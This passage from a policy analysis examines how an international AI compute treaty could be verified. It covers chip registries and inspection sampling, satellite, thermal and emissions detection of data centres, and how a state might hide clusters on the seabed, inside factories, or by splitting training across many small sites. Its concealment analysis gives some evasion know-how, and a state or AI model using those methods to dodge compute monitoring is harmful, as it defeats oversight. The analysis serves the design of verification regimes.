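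Inspectors must also be sure they are examining the chip they selected. Otherwise, a host with 99 real chips could appear to account for 100 by showing one of them twice, or by presenting a dummy with the right sticker, as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did. Attestation would expose both tricks. Shavit doubts attestation is enough against a government, because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its defences. He would add a physical examination, since most such attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide. If inspectors recognise a substitute only half the time, they need twice as many checks.

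A missing chip may also have an innocent explanation. If 0.5% of the entries are out of date because of repairs or slow paperwork, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding at least one discrepancy even though nobody has diverted anything. The owner would need time to find the chip or explain its absence, but the deadline would have to be too short for the owner to bring it back from a secret site.

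The sampling scheme comes from Shavit, whose version checks whether a chip took part in a forbidden training run as well as whether it is still there. In his design, each chip saves a trace of the model it is working on at random moments, on average once every ten days. About 95% of the chips used for a month would then carry evidence, and he reduces f accordingly.

He estimated how many checks this would take worldwide, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A 90% chance of detecting a training run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end would require about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

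This is encouraging, but the number of inspectors needed grows with the industry. Shavit's ten million chips equal 30 million H100-equivalents, which the world probably passed during 2026. At 50 million, meeting the same threshold would take nearly 400 inspectors. If sales keep growing at the current rate, it would take more than 1,000 by the end of 2027.

### Chips sold before tracking began

Random checks can't find a chip that was never in the registry. Chips sold before tracking began therefore have to be declared, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing capacity to be declared when an agreement starts. Concentrated ownership makes this easier, because seven companies could register more than three-quarters of Epoch's 2025 total. Many of these chips lack the security features an inspector would want, but Baker and colleagues think engineers could fit external monitoring devices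 to them.

The remaining chips are those whose owners are unknown or unwilling to declare them. Shavit concedes that governments may be unable to upgrade or even locate some older chips. His system can't reliably detect training runs small enough to use only these chips, but he expects the chips to matter less as newer ones get faster.

Chips sold before 2026 should quickly shrink as a share of the world's computing power. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, these chips will make up about 38% of the total at the end of 2026, 15% a year later and 6% at the end of 2028. This is reassuring if the concern is that a cheat might overtake the leading developers, who will be using far larger clusters by then.

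The old chips' shrinking share is much less reassuring under an agreement with a fixed compute limit. A million H100-equivalents working together could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit in any of the treaty proposals, in about a month, and could still do so in 2028 however small their share had become. An agreement might also stop that share from shrinking, since two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would cap chip production.

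The number of old chips falls only when they fail or somebody scraps them. Good public data on how long AI chips last are scarce, but the interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run give a rough upper limit on failures in a well-run cluster. If every interruption had destroyed a chip, which is far too pessimistic, the cluster would have lost about 17% of its chips a year, and half would have failed after about four years. At a loss of 5% a year, losing half would take more than 13 years.

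Obsolescence doesn't remove chips as reliably as failure does. A company retires a chip when a newer one would earn more from the same electricity and floor space. Epoch assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 2022 chips during 2023, but it expects no retirements in 2026 because demand for older models is still strong. A state that can't buy new chips has even less reason to give up old ones. For the same work, an A100 needs nearly twice as much electricity as an H100, which is a nuisance for a secret project but rarely a reason to abandon it. (It does make the site easier to notice.)

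Chips can become harder to track once they are retired. Retired chips usually still work, and their owner may sell them to a dealer, who splits them among unknown buyers. A registry would need to record second-hand sales and scrapping as carefully as first deliveries, or even the best-documented chips could disappear once their original owners no longer need them.

Better algorithms also make the monitors' job harder. If the computing needed for a dangerous capability halves every two years, a stock of hidden chips that loses 10% of its computing power a year becomes more useful over time. After four years it would have about two-thirds of its original computing power, but the capability would require only a quarter as much as it did at the start. Shavit's expectation that old chips will become less important therefore holds for the most advanced models of the day, but not for a fixed level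 of capability.

Waiting for the old chips to wear out is therefore a poor plan, and when the registry starts matters more than how quickly they fail. At the current rate of growth, a registry opened at the end of 2026 would have to trace more than twice as much existing computing power as one opened a year earlier.

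## How small can a data centre be before outside observers miss it?

Monitors can't use a registry to find undeclared chips, so they have to search for the buildings that house them. Every search method has a detection floor, a facility size below which it no longer finds data centres reliably. For facilities that nobody is trying to hide, the best published floor for satellite photographs is about 10 MW, but it comes from one small test of whether software could recognise data centres. Finding unknown sites from public sources is harder. The best-documented public search is more likely to miss sites below 100 MW, according to its researchers.

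### What gives a data centre away

From above, the main hall of a large data centre looks like a warehouse, with a flat, pale roof and a large footprint, but the equipment around it looks different. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its public database of AI data centres, names three features that together distinguish data centres from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to recognise each of these, and adds the gas turbines that some sites use as their main power supply.

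| Feature | Appearance from above | What can mislead an observer |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large circular fans | Some large commercial buildings have them too |
| Air-cooled chillers | Rows of boxes with many small fans | The fans show up only in images finer than about 30 cm per pixel |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes without fans, close to the hall | They resemble shipping containers |
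| Substation | A grey open lot with transformers and cables | It may be indoors, as is common in China and the UAE, or serve a neighbour |
| Gas turbines | Rows of larger units with round exhaust stacks | The power plant may be some distance away |

Construction gives observers more time to spot a data centre. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, and satellite images can show the site being cleared, then the foundations, steel frame, roof, and cooling and power equipment. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* dates the first land clearing at the Nebraska site to November 2021 and the first working building to April 2024, so an observer had more than two years' notice. A small data centre may give no such notice, because it can be installed in an existing building.

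Below a certain size, observers can see a data centre in satellite images without recognising it, so higher resolution helps less than one might expect. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images in which each pixel covers 10 by 10 metres. A 100,000-square-metre campus fills about 1,000 of those pixels, a 2,000-square-metre building fills 20, and a 12-metre container fills about a third of one. A commercial image at 50 cm per pixel shows the container clearly but does not distinguish it from an ordinary shipping container.

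### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

Epoch's researchers usually start a search from a written lead, such as a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or someone else's database. In two cases, they already knew roughly where to look. When they learned that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned the county in Google Earth, found large buildings on freshly cleared land, and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They also came across other Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta data centre in an Ohio business park.

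Permits supply much of the remaining detail. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit that lists their number and capacity. Business Insider gathered these permits from every US state and identified 1,240 data-centre sites, according to a developer's blog post, *American Data Centers*. One entry, for a site in Mesa, Arizona, lists the company as Platypus Development LLC and cites a securities filing to link it to Apple. The entry estimates the site's power at 56 MW to 112 MW, depending on how much of the generators' capacity the site is assumed to need. Permits can reveal a site that looks unremarkable from above, but only where the government publishes them.

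Once Epoch has a good image, it estimates power in five steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure their fans.
2. Estimate the capacity of each unit from a model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
3. Add up the capacity and divide it by a "cooling overhead", which allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The result is the IT power.
4. Multiply the IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, or by 1.4 for most others, to get the peak power of the whole site.
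5. Infer the type of chip from what the owner has been buying, and divide the IT power by the power that each chip and its supporting equipment need.

The same fan can run at different operating points, so the actual cooling capacity could be twice or half the model's estimate. Epoch has found smaller errors in practice. Two estimates almost exactly matched a known cooling capacity, and others were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 MW would usually draw between about 70 and 140 MW. These checks probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch adjusted the model using the same reference data.

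Even with a correct fan count, estimating a data centre's computing load takes judgement. For one Google building in Omaha, the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity from seven cooling towers, and a permit confirmed the figure to within 1%. Yet Epoch estimates that each finished building at the site has only 79 MW of IT power. Spare towers and cautious design for hot days may explain the gap, but treating cooling capacity as computing load would overstate the load by a factor of more than two. Misidentifying equipment causes worse errors, as when Epoch first estimated an implausible 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

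Other evidence can narrow the range. For the OpenAI and Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six sources that put each building between 139 and 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW. Inferring the chips from the power is less reliable when the site's owner is unknown, because the guess about the chips depends on the owner.

Epoch estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity by 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A year earlier the figure was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. That is fast progress for a small non-profit with no access to classified images. But the 46% isn't a detection rate, because Epoch favours large sites, mostly American ones, that began operating in 2024 or later. The missing capacity therefore includes many sites that nobody has tried to find. Some large sites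 are also hard to identify. Amazon's standard building, for example, has no obvious fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists tested what observers can learn from photographs of two sites whose locations were already public. One was a 100 MW facility in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna Data Centers, announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the perimeter and disturbed ground, so the announcement was accurate. An image from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards, but an observer could not have told from it that a data centre would be built there.

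On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. A photograph taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations. Rapid work in between might explain the difference, but images from late May and June show builders still laying what look like concrete slabs, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had also moved its target from operation by the third quarter of 2025 to completion of a first phase in December 2026, and the later date fits the images much better.

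The other site was Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. An October 2025 image shows three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 MW and 150 MW, and the third looked about as big as the second, which suggested a total of roughly 308 MW. The utility's own figure for the total was 300 MW. Epoch's cooling method gave a wide range of about 200 to 500 MW, which included that figure. The substation estimate was better only because the utility had already published the capacity of a similar-sized substation.

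Colossus also shows how overhead pictures can expose a broken commitment. The federation reports that xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but that an aerial photograph showed 35 in spring 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and the October satellite image shows 12.

These results are good for checking a known site, as a treaty monitor would with a declared facility, but they are of little help in judging how well a search would find an unknown one. The federation warns that satellite photographs are poorly suited to identifying data centres from scratch, partly because the buildings can be too generic. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) likewise uses overhead images to confirm addresses from existing records, and cautions that some new facilities may not appear in the available images yet.

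Cost is another obstacle. The federation puts commercial images at between $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At $15, imaging the UAE once would cost about $1.3 million and imaging China about $144 million, excluding the cost of analysis. A government with its own satellites wouldn't pay those prices, and a sensible search would skip deserts and mountains, but analysts would still need a way to sort millions of buildings.

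### Can satellites tell whether a site is running?

A finished data centre looks much the same in a photograph whether or not it is in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest using thermal imaging to tell the difference, because a working data centre may stay in a narrow temperature range all day as its chips run and its cooling system removes the heat.

Most of the published demonstrations come from companies that sell monitoring. In December 2025 SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a site in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5 metres per pixel, which shows heat from active cooling systems and substations. According to DataCentreNews UK, the company says it can take such images by day and night, and that a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. The site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, so the image also illustrates that heat doesn't distinguish AI from other computing.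 At 3.5 metres per pixel, a 12-metre container would cover two or three pixels, enough to show a warm spot but not to identify the container.

SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a more useful negative result, though from a drone rather than a satellite. A 50 MW building had a reported start date of October 2025 and a full set of cooling equipment on its roof, but the equipment was uniformly cold, so SynMax concluded that the building wasn't operating. An analyst who relied on the start date and the fan count would have credited the owner with 50 MW of computing that wasn't yet running.

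Independent researchers have barely begun to study data centres' heat, and nobody has yet published an estimate of the smallest data centre that thermal images can detect. *Growing Satellite Data Applications for the Energy Sector* (Friedland and Holloway, 2025) proposes, as future work, a study of how several data centres' heat signatures change over time. The Federation of American Scientists also left thermal images to later research. Ordinary satellite photographs can sometimes show whether a data centre is running. In *CoreWeave Chester VA*, Epoch AI judged a building to be operational from coloured smears on its cooling fans, which appear because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments while the blades turn.

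The best independent evidence on detecting activity from space concerns exhaust gases. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) studied the gas power plant that supplies Colossus 2, a newer site near Memphis with a computing load of almost 1 GW. They used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures air pollution over North America every hour. They rotated each image so that the wind blew in the same direction, then averaged the readings over two-week periods. They also subtracted the pollution already present before the turbines arrived, and calibrated the result against seven power plants that measure their own emissions.

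The plume first appeared in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour. After February 2026 it averaged 870 ± 165 kg an hour, about 19 times the 47 kg expected from the 41 permanent turbines in the plant's permit. Most of the turbines on site were temporary and lacked the equipment that removes these gases.

The authors say their method would have detected nothing if emissions had been at the permitted level, even though the site is one of the largest AI sites in the world. The method is therefore more useful for checking for dirty turbines than for finding data centres. They estimate that the turbines without controls emitted 0.93 g per kilowatt-hour of capacity. At that rate, 47 kg an hour corresponds to about 50 MW, so the method would miss a site of that size even if its turbines were dirty. TEMPO's pixels also cover about nine square kilometres each, which is far too coarse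 to pick out a building.

### How good is the evidence for a 10 MW floor?

The 10 MW figure comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), software designed to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The smallest was a university cluster.

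Four sites are too few to show that small data centres can't be found. A classifier that recognises half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. None of the four was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results would be the same whether the smallest detectable size was 4 MW or 9 MW.

The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites it covers. If there were ten, software that misses one large site in five would still have an 11% chance of finding them all. They also don't report how many ordinary buildings the software wrongly flagged, which matters because software that flagged every building would get a perfect score too. They acknowledge that their floor rests on a single analysis, and that more effort or an intelligence agency's resources might reveal smaller sites.

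Their argument about cooling is better, and it doesn't depend on Clymer's sample. Removing 10 MW of heat takes a different kind of equipment than removing 1 MW. The table uses their three sizes. Its building counts are their percentages multiplied by 6 million, the approximate number of commercial buildings in the United States.

| | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 100 H100-equivalents |
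|---|---|---|---|
| Steady load | 10 MW | 1 MW | 0.1 MW |
| Cooling | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Two to six small indoor units with outdoor condensers |
| Ordinary buildings with similar equipment | Few with towers of this size | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices: 3%, or about 180,000 | Packaged air conditioning: 43%, or about 2.6 million |
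| Data centres worldwide with at least this load (2023 estimate) | 335–1,325 | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 10,000–30,000 |

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but its cooling equipment would be of a size that normally serves a much larger building. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 43% of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3% of smaller ones. But most commercial buildings are small, so that 3% is still well over 100,000 buildings. One cooling tower beside a small building is therefore weak evidence of a data centre, but several tall ones are much stronger evidence, because the towers on ordinary small buildings are mostly modest rooftop units.

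At 1,000 H100-equivalents this mismatch disappears. Chiller plants are common on mid-sized commercial buildings, and even centimetre-resolution photographs taken from the side by an aircraft would show nothing unusual. At 100, the cooling looks like the air conditioning on any office or shop. Detectability declines steeply because the facility becomes less distinctive while the number of buildings it could be mistaken for rises more than tenfold.

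A size threshold also depends on what counts as one site. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* generally treats buildings less than 10 km apart as a single data centre if they share an owner or operator, so three 8 MW buildings with the same owner on one estate would count as a 24 MW site. Software that examines buildings one at a time might miss all three.

### Why electricity records don't settle it

A data centre's electricity use is unusually steady. Most commercial buildings use far less power at night, while a cluster during a training run uses almost the same amount at 3 a.m. as at noon.

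Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also have flat loads, so a flat load alone doesn't identify a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, and some reach 500 MW. At 1 MW, large hospitals, hotels, cold stores and telephone exchanges have similar loads.

Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining power records with images because they consider the two independent. A building that looks ordinary may use an unusual amount of electricity, and vice versa. If one in 100 of the 180,000 buildings with chillers also had a steady 1 MW load, checking both would cut the list to 1,800, which inspectors could work through in a few years. The real gain would be smaller, because the clues aren't fully independent for the buildings that matter most. A large hospital has chillers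 and backup generators and runs all night, so every test that flags a small data centre would flag the hospital too.

The records also belong to the utility. An American regulator might obtain them for Ohio, but an American treaty monitor would need China's help to obtain them for Guizhou. Satellite images can be taken without permission. A site with its own generators may not appear in the utility's records, so generating power on site is one of the simpler ways to hide a data centre.

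### The same 10 MW holds more computing each year

Satellites and utilities detect heat and power, while a treaty would limit computing. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at 10 MW. That assumes about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, and newer chips need much less for the same computing.

Google's Omaha site shows the change within a single campus. It has an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, or 1.19 kW each. Epoch projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kW each. A facility just under 10 MW would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents at today's average and about 22,900 at the 2028 average, 2.7 times as many, but would look the same from above.

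These averages understate the problem because they include Google's oldest chips, whereas somebody building a new facility would fill it with new ones. Each building in Omaha has about 79 MW of IT power, so the difference between Epoch's successive totals gives the rate for each building's hardware separately.

| Building | Operational | H100-equivalents added | kW for each | Would fit in 10 MW |
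|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 1.98 | 5,100 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 1.65 | 6,100 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 0.71 | 14,100 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 0.26 | 38,500 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 0.20 | 50,800 |

The last two rows are guesses about buildings that Google hadn't started by May 2026, when the land was cleared but empty. H100-equivalents measure peak speed, and speed on real work may not rise as much. A smuggler with a stock of old H100s gains nothing from the trend. But for buildings that already exist, the figure more than doubled in under two years, from 6,100 to 14,100.

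The lowest threshold for a hardware ban in the treaty proposals is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. A cluster with that much computing power would need 16.5 MW using the chips in Omaha's second building, well above the supposed floor for detection. It would need 7.1 MW using the chips in the third building, and only about 2 MW using those projected for the fifth. To keep finding clusters this powerful as chips become more efficient, monitors would have to detect sites as small as the ones Clymer's software missed, among buildings whose chillers attract no attention.

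Denser hardware may help outside observers a little. Epoch expects designs without visible outdoor cooling, such as Amazon's, to become less practical as more power goes into each rack. A small building with a lot of cooling beside it is also easier to notice than a large building with the same amount. The benefit is limited because a 2 MW site still has only 2 MW of heat to remove, however dense its hardware.

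## Could a state hide AI hardware on purpose, in one site or in many?

The 10 MW floor for satellite detection applies to buildings that nobody tried to hide. A government breaking an agreement would try to hide them, and it also controls the utilities and customs offices that hold much of the evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They say deliberate concealment has been little studied, so these figures are judgements, not test results. A state could also split the hardware into clusters far below 10 MW, with some loss of efficiency.

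### A cluster on the seabed

In the most detailed public study of a single hidden site, Teague and colleagues asked whether monitors would notice 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea. Underwater data centres already exist, but they are small. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed steel capsule off the Orkney islands from 2018 to 2020, using 240 kW. A partly submerged facility near Shanghai, built by the Chinese company Highlander, was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

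The imagined cluster would draw 150 to 200 MW. At 2 MW per underwater capsule, or pod, it would need 75 to 100 pods on 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. No independently verified underwater installation has reached 2 MW. A state with recent chips might need fewer pods. The newest working building at Google's Omaha site uses about 0.71 kW per H100-equivalent, and at that rate the cluster would need 71 MW and 36 pods.

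All of this power ends up as heat in the water. To find the cluster that way, a satellite would have to show that the sea surface above it was unusually warm:

temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

Teague and colleagues chose a case that favours detection by satellite, in which a cluster 100 metres wide releases 200 MW of heat that warms only the top 10 metres of the sea. Warming a cubic metre of seawater by 1°C takes about 4 million joules, so a current of 0.17 metres per second keeps the rise to 0.3°C, and one of 0.5 metres per second keeps it to 0.1°C. Sea temperatures naturally vary by at least 0.3°C. In a lake or a sheltered inlet, the water could warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C, which a satellite might well detect.

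Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for 100 km, but that was a 5,900 MW plant releasing its water at the surface. Ordinary thermal satellites have pixels about 100 metres across, and clouds block their view. SatVu's images are sharper, but its sensor lacks the pair of infrared channels that scientists use to correct sea temperatures for moisture in the air.

Sound travels further than heat. The pods' transformers would hum at 100 or 120 Hz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. Teague and colleagues estimate the hum at 127 to 147 decibels one metre from the source, on the scale used underwater, and assume that a hydrophone (an underwater microphone) could pick it out of the background at about 75 decibels. The sound can therefore lose 52 to 72 decibels on the way. Their formula for shallow water is

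loss in decibels = 15 × log₁₀(distance in metres)

which gives a range of 3 to 60 km. They consider 5 to 20 km more realistic, because the seabed weakens the sound further over long distances. The US Navy's fixed hydrophones can hear submarines from hundreds of kilometres away, but they rely on a deep layer of the ocean that channels sound, and little noise from a pod in 35 metres of water would reach it.

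Hydrophones would therefore probably have to be inside the suspected country's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast. If each has a range of 10 km, about 50 would cover 1,000 km of coastline. A hum would be weak evidence of a cluster, because ships, pumping stations and offshore platforms produce the same tone, and a single wind turbine may be louder than the whole cluster. An underwater drone could check by imaging the seabed with sonar, but an alert host would probably hear it coming, so Teague and colleagues think an agreement should give monitors an explicit right to use such drones. A state that refused would attract suspicion even if no one had found a pod.

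The ships are more likely to reveal the project. Only about 60 vessels lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle a power cable of the required size. They broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has stopped broadcasting. Pods also need yards that can build large pressure vessels. Between 14 and 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which requires similar skills. Analysts already use satellite images to follow work in shipyards.

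Repairs would bring ships back after construction. At the rate in Meta's Llama 3 training run, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted every half hour. Servers in Microsoft's sealed, nitrogen-filled capsule failed at about an eighth of the usual rate. Even if every kind of fault became that rare, the cluster would be interrupted about six times a day, and nitrogen doesn't prevent faults in the optical links. Crews can't open a pod without lifting it out of the water, so the operator would have to either send ships repeatedly or install a lot of spare equipment and accept a slow training run.

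Shipping records would not reveal a cable laid before monitoring began, and one laid beside a new wind farm would look normal. Highlander's Shanghai facility already gets most of its power from offshore wind. Teague and colleagues present their heat and sound figures as order-of-magnitude estimates and did not test them at sea.

### Underground and disguised sites on land

Teague and colleagues think a state would be more likely to hide a cluster in a mine, an excavated cavity or an ordinary-looking industrial building than on the seabed. Technicians can reach the machines, equipment arrives in normal deliveries, and construction needs no special ships. Such a site may be easier to detect than a seabed cluster once running, but harder to detect during construction. They make this comparison briefly in their conclusion, without calculations, so it is much weaker evidence than their seabed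 study.

Rough arithmetic suggests that 100,000 H100-equivalents would also be hard to hide on land. A cluster drawing 150 MW inside a mountain would still have to release 150 MW of heat outside it. Diesel generators running at 40% efficiency would burn about 900,000 litres a day to power it, enough to fill 30 tanker lorries. A gas pipeline or grid connection would remove the need for lorries, but someone would have to build it, and a large new energy supply to a mine that produces no ore would raise suspicion.

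A working factory is better cover because people expect it to use power and give off heat. Analysts would have to compare its electricity use with its output. An aluminium smelter uses roughly 14 megawatt-hours for each tonne of metal. If chips took 150 MW of its supply for a year, the smelter would produce about 94,000 tonnes less than its electricity use implied. That is a large discrepancy if neither figure has been falsified, but both may come from the suspected government. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents using recent chips needs only about 7 MW. In a smelter drawing 500 MW, the difference would be 1.4%, which no outside analyst could distinguish from normal variation.

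### Why training normally needs one large site

Splitting a cluster would remove most of these physical clues, but it would make training less efficient. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over many thousands of steps. In each step, groups of chips process different examples and work out how the parameters should change. They average their results before the next step to keep all copies of the model the same.

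For a model with 160 billion parameters, one full set of changes takes up about 640 gigabytes, at four bytes per parameter. A data-centre link running at 400 gigabits per second can send it in 13 seconds. A typical household internet connection of 100 megabits per second takes 14 hours. Repeating that at every training step would take far too long, which is why developers build large clusters in one place.

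Low-communication training weakens this limit. In a family of methods called DiLoCo, each cluster trains its own copy of the model for several steps, then shares a compressed version of the total change. If clusters exchange results every 19 steps and compress them 150-fold, the same household connection needs less than six minutes for each exchange, or about 18 seconds per step. Newer versions keep computing while the data is being sent. However, the copies diverge between exchanges, and averaging them wastes some of the work, more of it with more clusters.

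### What MIRI's simulation found

The draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to register any cluster faster than 16 H100s. Scher and his colleagues belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. Their colleague Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated how much training a developer could do without exceeding that limit at any one site. He assumed that the sites had household-speed connections and that training could last up to about two years. The table shows his cheapest results.

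| Total training | Clusters | Hardware cost | Efficiency | Equivalent well-designed run in one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the draft treaty's ban) | 2 | $1.6 million | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model) | 625 | $441 million | 15% | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

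Efficiency is the share of the chips' work that remains useful after the losses from splitting that work up. The last column also accounts for memory, because a small cluster can hold only a fairly small model, and training a small model on ever more data brings diminishing returns.

The first row is the most troubling for the draft treaty. Two clusters with 32 chips in total could exceed the treaty's training limit while each drawing about 20 kW, roughly as much as 16 American homes. Neither satellites nor electricity records would distinguish such a site from a small business.

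The bottom row is less alarming than it looks, because $3.8 billion buys the cheat a model about as good as an ordinary run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would produce, which is the estimated training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023. Better methods would make the new model more capable than GPT-4, but developers with large clusters can use those methods too. Rahman concludes that distributed training can match current frontier models, but his adjusted figures don't support this at the top of the range. He objects that the adjustment is too harsh on models trained on moderately too much data, because developers often accept the excess to get a model that is cheaper to run. But the ratio of data to model size in the bottom row is 51 times the optimum, which is well beyond moderate.

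The two-year limit comes from an argument about waiting. A developer who trains for too long loses to one who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. The longest sensible run is therefore

1 ÷ (growth in hardware efficiency + growth in software efficiency + growth in spending)

with each growth rate expressed as a continuous rate per year. At today's rates this is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow all three enough to raise it to 740 days. So the agreement itself would give a secret project more time to finish, although it would also give monitors more time to find the project.

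The simulation's result for 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, requires only a short extrapolation from actual training runs. The largest published run with these methods, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model with about 73 billion parameters. The result for 10^26 FLOP requires extrapolating about 200-fold from that run. Rahman took his main efficiency estimates from experiments with no more than 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and he extends them to as many as 250 times more copies. Under one set of pessimistic assumptions, the useful output of a network of 2,000 clusters falls by almost half.

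He also assumes that the cheat has enough fresh training data and that all the clusters finish their work at the same time, but he doesn't account for any future improvement in the cheat's methods. Nobody has publicly trained a frontier-scale model across hundreds of small sites, so the node counts and costs in the lower half of the table could be far off.

### The 16-H100 limit and the memory rule

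The draft treaty already forbade distributed training. It defined a cluster to include chips in the same place, chips joined by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, and any chips networked to work together. The ban would be hard to enforce, because if inspectors found one small cluster, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

The definition also measured clusters only by speed. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster of them could stay under the limit with more than three times the memory of 16 H100s. The extra memory would let it hold a larger model and lose less efficiency. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a second limit, under which owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

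According to MIRI's announcement, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many clusters. Rahman's full paper also reports the fivefold increase, but estimates that a 10^25 FLOP run would cost only about 50% more. Under either estimate, the added cost is a few tens of millions of dollars, which would not stop a government.

The number of sites matters more. If monitors had a 2% chance of finding any given cluster, independently of the others, they would have a 50% chance of finding at least one of 34 clusters, and a 97% chance with five times as many. The rule also places little burden on honest owners, since standard eight-GPU H100 servers have only half the permitted memory.

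However, the memory limit does not affect the smallest violation, the two-cluster network in the table. Each of its sites has 16 H100s, so it already complies with both limits, and with a 2% chance of detection per site, its total chance of exposure is about 4%. The 10^26 FLOP network also uses clusters of 16 H100s, so the memory limit mainly affects the runs between these two extremes.

Inspectors who found a cluster would also need evidence that it was working with others elsewhere, since many companies and universities lawfully own a server or two. Internet traffic is unlikely to provide that evidence, because the clusters need less than 40 megabits per second, below the average American household's upload speed, and most traffic is encrypted. Rahman rates traffic monitoring as having very little value, even against a private company. Shutting down one cluster may not stop the training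 run either, because newer training methods can tolerate the loss of some clusters.

### People, purchases and intelligence

Monitors could also learn about a secret project from the people who work on it or supply it. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include protection for whistleblowers and four include interviews or human intelligence. Two of the proposals, the draft treaty and the paper by Scher and Thiergart, include monitoring of where AI researchers work. If several leading researchers moved to an unnamed employer, that would be a clue to a secret project.

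These sources weaken as sites shrink, because smaller sites have fewer employees and attract less public attention. If each person who understands a project has a 1% chance per year of revealing it, a project with 500 such people is almost certain to leak within two years. The chance falls to 63% with 50 people and 10% with five.

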